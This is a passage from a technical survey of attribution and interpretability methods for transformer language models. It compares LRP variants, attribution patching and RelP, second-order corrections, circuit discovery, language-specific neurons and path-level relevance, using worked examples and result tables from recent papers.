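Leave-one-out can give low scores to words that duplicate each other, such as "great" and "amusing" in the earlier movie example. The softmax can cause this within a single attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 to three tokens, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If attention to either of the first two tokens is blocked, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives both tokens a score of zero, even though blocking both lowers the output to 0.

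Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and compare it to two soldiers shooting a prisoner, where either shot alone would be fatal. The prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped, so each soldier, tested alone, seems not to be responsible for the death.

In this example, LRP with constant attention weights gives each of the two tokens 0.5. AttnLRP gives each 0.25 through its value, and the softmax absorbs the rest. To see why, let $x_j$ be the attention scores, $s_j$ the attention weights, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to weight $j$. The derivative with respect to a score is then

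$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If every token with a sizeable weight has the same $g$, the differences between those tokens are zero, and the derivative is almost zero. AttnLRP's softmax rule is Gradient × Input for that layer, so it has the same problem. Edin and colleagues reduce it by recalculating the softmax with flatter weights during the backward pass. This gives more weight to tokens with different values of $g$, so the differences are no longer all zero.

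Self-repair may partly explain why leave-one-out did badly in the IMDB deletion test, since a long review often contains several words that express the same opinion. The test also deleted tokens in blocks of 16, and single-token scores do not directly measure the effect of deleting a block.

Removing a word also gives the model an unusual input, as in the subtraction problems. BERT normally uses the attention mask to hide padding at the end of a text, not words within a sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness with two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of a change to the input, and the model's training must have included that kind of change. Ordinary leave-one-out fails the second condition, as do deletion tests, which usually remove many more words.

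### What the grammar test assumes

The grammar test leaves the sentence intact, but like the earlier verb tests, it assumes that the model relies on the subject rather than other clues. BERT can also find such clues after the verb. The parser that identified the subjects also makes mistakes, but these affect every method equally.

Each metric captures only part of an explanation. A method gets a perfect reciprocal rank if it ranks the subject first, even if all its other scores are wrong. Correlation with leave-one-out uses every word's score but depends heavily on the largest values. A deletion test uses only the ranking of the words by score. The order of two methods can therefore differ between tests without contradiction.

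Constant attention weights also did better than AttnLRP in the grammar test on GPT-2 Small. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports the opposite order in a deletion test on 300 ordinary sentences, where AttnLRP scored 0.066 and constant attention weights scored 0.049. The paper's own method scored 0.085, and Information Flow Routes, which traces information through attention, scored 0.084.

The same paper gives an example of what can be missed when attention weights are treated as constant. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", earlier research had found attention heads that detect the repeated name and suppress it, partly by changing the queries of later heads. When "Bob" was the answer being explained, the second "Bob" received 26% of the positive relevance with constant attention weights and 2% with AttnLRP. A lower score makes sense for a word that triggers suppression,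 and treating attention weights as constant prevents relevance from being assigned through the queries. But the paper notes that no one knows the correct percentage.

### A rule for each kind of change

A formula from *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why neither product rule always wins. The method runs the model once on the original text and once with the chosen words replaced by an end-of-text token. It then divides the actual change in the output among the words. For an attention weight $p$ and a value $v$, the change in their product is

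$$\Delta(pv) = \bar p\,\Delta v + \bar v\,\Delta p$$

where the bars denote averages over the two runs. Suppose the weight is 0.5 without the words and 0.6 with them, and the value is 1 without them and 3 with them. The product rises from 0.5 to 1.8. The value accounts for 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 of this change and the weight for 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

If the attention weight doesn't change, the value gets all the relevance, as in the rule that treats attention weights as constant. If the weight and the value both start from zero, each gets half, as in AttnLRP. Each rule is therefore right for one kind of comparison. The rule that comes closer on a real text depends on how much the missing words change attention, which can vary between models, layers and sentences.

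### Tests on newer models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used LRP to examine wrong answers by small, open-weight Qwen3 language models. They scored each input token by its contribution to the logit difference between the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They then masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token's logit no longer exceeded the alternative's.

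Across 60 failures in mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, this took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with constant attention weights and 3.7 with an ordinary gradient method. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but the model wrote one. The gradient method highlighted words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods gave more relevance to "not allowed" and "commas".

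Tan and colleagues consider the two LRP methods comparable for this purpose. The study doesn't report how many random tokens one would have to mask, so some changes may have come from damage to the prompt. It also covers only failures with a clear alternative token, which made up 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

AttnLRP did less well on long texts and long answers. Liang and colleagues tested seven methods on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. They explained the probability of the model's whole response, including its reasoning, and measured how quickly that probability fell as they deleted the most relevant words. A lower score is better:

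| Task | Perturbation | AttnLRP | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tracking a variable through ten steps | 0.466 | 0.357 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Mathematics | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |

AttnLRP did worse than Information Flow Routes and FlashTrace, a method for responses of many tokens, on all 13 tasks. DeltaTrace was best on ten. The test suits DeltaTrace particularly well, because the method divides up the effect of masking words and the test measures the effect of deleting them. That advantage doesn't explain why the other two methods beat AttnLRP. AttnLRP's earlier successes came mostly from explaining a single token or class and may not carry over to a response of hundreds of tokens.

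LRP did better in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which tested models that process gene activity instead of ordinary text. Two of these models build on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. LRP ranked the inputs best on every architecture. In one model, replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with constant attention weights hardly changed the ranking of the genes (correlations of 0.95 and 0.999), although the same choice matters a lot for BERT on SST-2.

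### Hidden states without an answer key

All these tests start from the model's output and check the scores of its inputs. They don't check the relevance of the hidden states in between, which can be wrong even if the word scores are right. Suppose one word is the only input to two hidden neurons, which contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4. A rule that gives each neuron a relevance of 2 is wrong about both. But both neurons pass all their relevance back to the same word, which still gets the correct score of 4.

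The tests are even less informative when the goal is to explain a hidden state, as in the 2017 translation study, because a hidden state has no single readout. We know from grammar that the subject should matter for the choice between "is" and "are", but nobody knows how much it should contribute to each neuron in a middle layer.

One could adapt leave-one-out by removing a word, recomputing the hidden state and comparing each neuron's change with its entry in the word's contribution vector. Value Zeroing does something similar within one layer, but it reduces the change to a single distance. Comparing neurons individually would preserve more detail, though unusual inputs and interchangeable words would still distort the result.

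## 2025–2026: Scoring neurons, heads and circuits inside language models

Recent work on language models often focuses more on what each hidden neuron contributed to the output than on which words formed a hidden state. The backward pass that scores the words also scores the neurons, since it passes through them first. In the two-word example, the pass for $s = 9$ assigned relevance 6 and 3 to the hidden neurons, then 3 and 6 to the words. The score of a larger component, such as an attention head, is the sum of the relevance of the neurons in its output, as in the 2019 study of translation heads.

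Researchers can check neuron scores by switching neurons off, which can reveal mistakes that don't show in the word scores. For example, a faulty rule might give two neurons a relevance of 2 each, when switching off one lowers the output by 3 and switching off the other lowers it by 1.

### Activation patching and its shortcuts

The usual experiment is activation patching, which compares two prompts. After "Then, Lee and Evelyn went to the lake. Lee gave a grape to", the right continuation is "Evelyn". In the patch prompt the two names swap roles, so the right continuation is "Lee". A researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces one component's value $n$ with its value $n'$ from the patch prompt, and lets the later layers continue from there. The component's effect is the change in an output measure $\mathcal{L}$, here the logit of "Evelyn" minus the logit of "Lee":

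$$c = \mathcal{L}(n') - \mathcal{L}(n)$$

Each component needs its own run. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 14,000 feed-forward neurons per layer, so testing everything this way is rarely practical. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from a single gradient:

$$\hat c_{\text{gradient}} = (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

*RelP*, from August 2025, replaces this gradient with a coefficient from LRP. The relevance of a neuron is its value times a coefficient $\rho$, which combines everything the propagation rules did between the output and that neuron. Relevance patching uses the same coefficient for a change in value:

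$$R = n\,\rho, \qquad \hat c_{\text{RelP}} = (n' - n) \cdot \rho$$

The coefficient is the modified gradient that the `detach()` shortcut computes, so the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching. If the patched value is zero, the estimate is $-R$, which means the method predicts that removing a neuron takes away exactly its relevance.

The two estimates can differ when the network normalises a state. Suppose a state has two neurons with the values 3 and 4, and the network divides both by their root mean square of 3.54 and outputs the first result, 0.85. Patching the first neuron to 0 lowers the output by 0.85. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.54 because, near the original value, lowering the neuron also lowers the divisor. RelP holds the divisor constant and correctly predicts 0.85.

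If the patch doubles both neurons' activations instead, normalisation cancels the change and the output stays the same. The gradient correctly predicts no effect, while RelP predicts a rise of 0.85. Neither estimate is better for every patch. Swapping two names probably changes the content of a hidden state more than its length, so RelP would be the better estimate there.

### Agreement with real patching

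The researchers used 100 pairs of prompts like the one about the lake. They measured the correlation between each estimate and the real patching effects for the residual stream (the running hidden state to which every block adds its output), the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs:

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | RelP | Attention: gradient | RelP | Feed-forward: gradient | RelP |
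|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
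| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the gains for feed-forward outputs were often very large. Part of the gradient's error in GPT-2 Small comes from the first feed-forward network, which acts almost like a second embedding and is very nonlinear.

The results for Qwen2 7B, the largest model, are much weaker. A correlation of 0.62 leaves most of the variation in the real effects unexplained. Because the test included only one model of that size, it is unclear whether the weaker results are due to size or to something particular to Qwen2 7B.

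The test also provides little evidence about single neurons, because the researchers summed the scores over all the neurons in each output before comparing them, so errors on individual neurons can cancel. This sum does not have the sign problem of the 2017 double sum, since every term measures an effect on the same output. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

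The gains don't depend on conserving relevance everywhere. The researchers used existing rules for normalisation, activation functions and gated products, but kept ordinary gradients, which don't conserve relevance, inside attention heads. They suggest that better rules inside attention heads might improve the scores for attention outputs, where the gains were smallest.

### From scores to circuits

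A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers rank the components by score and keep the highest. They then test the circuit $C$ by setting everything outside it to its average value over many prompts:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the fully averaged model and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, and should be close to 0.

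*RelP* tested this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M. It scored neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features meant to be easier to interpret. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those of integrated gradients, which needed ten steps per prompt. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, but it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

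Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found much smaller neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. With RelP, about 200 feed-forward neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement, and RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings. They selected the neurons using 300 sentence pairs per task and tested them on 40 others.

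Much of the improvement came from how Arora and colleagues defined a neuron. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of the feed-forward network's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the values before that matrix, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, which probably makes them more likely to take on separate roles.

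They also steered the model on questions that require it to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP only to select candidates for later experiments. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, both RelP and integrated gradients ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. A neuron's score can include or exclude effects that pass through later feed-forward networks. Including them credits two neurons in a chain for the same effect, while excluding them scores neurons that work mainly through later ones too low. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so the lower part of such a ranking depends heavily on this choice.

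### When the gradient estimate fails

RelP changes the gradient by fixed rules. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If the patch changes a component's value by $\delta = n' - n$, the error of the gradient estimate is

$$c - \hat c_{\text{gradient}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

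The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component, so it measures how the gradient changes along the patch. The full matrix would be far too large, but the formula uses only the product $H\delta$, which can be computed with one extra backward pass.

In the normalisation example, the gradient estimate was a fall of 0.54. The second-order term adds 0.29, which brings the estimate to 0.84 after rounding, close to the true 0.85. When the patch doubles both neurons, the correction is zero and the estimate remains correct. In this small example, the corrected estimate is accurate for both patches, while RelP is accurate for only one.

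The size of the correction relative to the estimate also serves as a warning:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat c_{\text{gradient}}|}$$

Here the score is 0.54. Zhang and Wang recommend checking components that score above about 0.3. In Pythia 410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

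In their analysis, most of the error comes from the later layers, not from the activation function of the patched component. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

For large patches, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects:

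| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The researchers estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on the 8-billion-parameter model. Five corrected steps worked very well on names, but a single correction more than doubled the error in Pythia 410M, where the patches were too large for one step. On factual questions, even five steps left errors of 40% to 50%. The patches for these questions came from replacing a word in the prompt with a random one, which may change the network too much for a local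 expansion to be accurate.

Zhang and Wang left RelP out because it works at a different granularity, so it is unknown which method gives better estimates for the same components.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead learn the errors of attribution patching from exact patching measurements. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the median error of a small sample can correct the rest. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time measuring the components with the largest estimates. When effects were averaged over many factual-question prompts, learned corrections cut the error by 75% to 79%. Much of the error is systematic, so averaging the estimates over more prompts does not remove it.

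### Neurons for one language

*CRANE* (January 2026) uses relevance to look for neurons in LLaMA 2 7B that the model needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. AttnLRP scores every feed-forward neuron at every token, and CRANE combines these scores into one value per neuron and text. For each language, a neuron then has a distribution of values over many texts. The method selects neurons whose distribution has a high kurtosis for one language and not for the others:

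$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the relevance values $R$. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron with relevance 1 in one text out of 100 and 0 in the others has a kurtosis of 98, compared with 1 for a neuron with relevance 1 in half the texts and 0 in the rest. Kurtosis does not depend on the sign or average size of the relevance. Selecting neurons by kurtosis can therefore miss a neuron that helps with every Vietnamese sentence and pick one that matters only for a few unusual texts.

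The researchers then set the selected neurons to zero and gave the model multiple-choice tests. The table shows its accuracy in percent. The random sets contain the same number of neurons from the same parts of the network.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Random, same number | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
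| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, same number | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same number | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

The Vietnamese result is the strongest. Removing the neurons selected by relevance lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 14.9 points, compared with 1.2 for random neurons. Removing neurons selected by how often they activate on Vietnamese text did not lower accuracy, so relevance identified important neurons that activation frequency missed.

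The effect is less specific to Vietnamese than it appears from these figures, because English accuracy also fell by 10.6 points and Chinese by 6.5. The tests have four answer options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The model lost all of its accuracy above that level on the Vietnamese test, two thirds of it on the Chinese test and half on the English test. Removing the English set eliminated a larger share of this above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese and Chinese than in English.

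The Chinese set failed the test, since removing it lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points, less than removing random neurons did, and lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 3.8. According to the paper, CRANE's sets beat the random ones in every setting on its measure of selectivity, but in its table the Chinese set scores 0.08 and the random set 0.15. The Chinese set did better on open-ended questions, where a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Removing it lowered the Chinese grade from 2.4 to 1.5, while removing random neurons lowered it to 2.2.

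Removing neurons chosen on the base version of the model had some of the same effects in the chat version. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered the grade for Vietnamese answers from 7.0 to 4.9 and barely changed the grade for English answers. Removing the English set lowered the English grade from 8.0 to 5.9, but it lowered the Vietnamese grade more, from 7.0 to 3.2.

Relevance alone would have produced three lists of neurons that looked equally convincing. It divides up the output the model produced, but doesn't establish what the model would do without those neurons, since other neurons might compensate or removing them might affect every language. Setting the neurons to zero measures both effects, and here it supports one list, casts doubt on another and shows that the English list is mostly general-purpose. However, zeroing many neurons puts the model in an unusual state, so the comparison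 with random sets matters, and the result applies to the whole set, not to each neuron in it.

### One vector for every component

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, score heads and neurons without a second prompt. They start with the vector $U_w$ that turns the final hidden state into the logit of a word $w$, and send it backwards through the network. At each layer and position, this gives a target vector $t$, and a component that adds a vector $x$ there has the score

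$$S(x) = x \cdot t$$

In the two-word example, $s = v_1 - v_2$, so the target for the hidden state is (1, −1), and the hidden state scores (6, −3) · (1, −1) = 9. One layer further back, the targets are (3, 0) for word A and (2, 0) for word B. Their embeddings are (1, 2) and (3, −1), so the words score 3 and 6, as before. Once the targets are known, scoring each further component takes only one dot product.

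The backward pass treats the attention weights, gates and normalisation as constant where this makes an operation linear. Each attention head combines three paths, through its values, queries and keys, using adjustable weights that add up to 1, and each gated feed-forward network combines two paths in the same way. By default, the value path gets a weight of a half, the query and key paths a quarter each, and the two feed-forward paths a half each. With these defaults, the formulas amount to AttnLRP's rules. The main additions are the adjustable weights and the use of the target vectors to score components. The comparisons did not include LRP.

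On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers restored components from the highest score to the lowest and measured how much of the model's original confidence returned. On factual statements, the area under this curve was 123.5 for the method and 81.4 for attribution patching. The area can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the answer makes the model more confident than it was originally. On the names task, the method scored 86.9, but ranking attention heads just by the size of their activations scored 93.1.

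They also compared their scores with real patching for all 1,024 heads on 200 prompts from the names task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. On long question-answering texts, scoring the components took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

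When the researchers varied the weights, word scores were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on values and the ungated feed-forward path. Component scores were best with only about 20% on those two and the rest on gates, queries and keys. The default weights are a compromise between these settings. A product rule that scores words well may therefore not be the best for scoring intermediate components, though this result comes from a single dataset of factual statements.

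The scores don't add up to the logit, mainly because of the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues report a normalised difference of 0.73, where 0 would mean exact conservation, compared with 1.01 for Gradient × Input.

### The relevance of a whole path

Scores for single neurons don't show which neurons work together. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, the basic unit is a path that passes through one neuron in each layer. Let $R(i \mid j)$ be the fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer below. The relevance of a path is the product of these fractions and the output's own share:

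$$R(n^{(0)}, \dots, n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)}) \prod_{l=1}^{L} R\big(n^{(l-1)} \mid n^{(l)}\big)$$

The relevances of all paths sum to 1. Adding up the relevances of the paths through one neuron gives its ordinary LRP score as a fraction of the total. Adding up those of the paths that pass through both of two neurons in different layers gives the neurons' joint relevance, much as one calculates joint probabilities.

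In the two-word example, the paths from each word to $s$ are:

| Path | Fractions | Path relevance | Part of $s = 9$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Word A, $v_1$, $s$ | 2/3 × 2/3 | 4/9 | 4 |
| Word B, $v_1$, $s$ | 1/3 × 2/3 | 2/9 | 2 |
| Word A, $v_2$, $s$ | −1/3 × 1/3 | −1/9 | −1 |
| Word B, $v_2$, $s$ | 4/3 × 1/3 | 4/9 | 4 |

The joint relevance of a word and a hidden neuron measures how much of the output came from that word through that neuron. Here, it shows that most of word B's contribution passes through $v_2$, which neither the word scores nor the neuron scores show on their own. One can calculate it without listing all the paths by setting the relevance of the other hidden neurons to zero during the backward pass and continuing to the words.

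To turn contributions into fractions, the framework divides each contribution $T_{ij}$ of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ by the total for $j$, and it requires this total to be positive:

$$R(i \mid j) = \frac{T_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} T_{i'j}}, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} > 0$$

The starting relevances must also have a positive sum. Individual contributions may be negative, so the measure, unlike a probability, can represent evidence against an output. Neuron $v_2$ fails the positive-sum condition at first because its contributions add up to −3. It passes if $T$ contains the ratios of the epsilon rule, which add up to 1.

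The condition rules out a total of zero but not one close to zero. The nearly cancelling inputs from the 2015 rules, 3 and −2.99, still get fractions of 300 and −299. A path's relevance is the product of its fractions, so two such neurons in a row can give a single path a relevance of 90,000, and other paths must cancel almost all of it. Normalisation makes the totals of different layers comparable but doesn't limit the relevance of individual paths, so the highest-ranked paths may be ones that nearly cancel each other. A rule that strengthens positive weights keeps the totals further from zero, but it understates opposing evidence.

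The researchers tested joint relevance by comparing it with the effect of removing neurons. For two groups of neurons in different layers, they took the full output, subtracted the outputs without each group and added back the output without both. If the full output is 10, and removing either group or both leaves 6, the result is 10 − 6 − 6 + 6 = 4, which is the part of the output that depends on both groups. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, this measure's correlation with joint relevance was 0.95 for pairs of layers and 0.45 for three layers. Adding the neurons' LRP scores instead gave correlations of 0.46 and 0.01. For channels in the image classifier VGG-16, the correlation for joint relevance reached 0.53.

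They tested only one sequence model, a recurrent network that reads 100 inputs and whose answer depends only on the input at step 80. The normalised method gave that input the most relevance, while an unnormalised version gave enormous scores to the earliest inputs. But the unnormalised rule multiplied positive contributions by 1.5 at every step without subtracting anything, which alone increases relevance more than 3,000-fold over 20 steps. The experiment confirms that repeated gains are harmful, but it doesn't show how joint relevance behaves in a language model, where residual connections and attention create far more paths, and positive and negative contributions can cancel.
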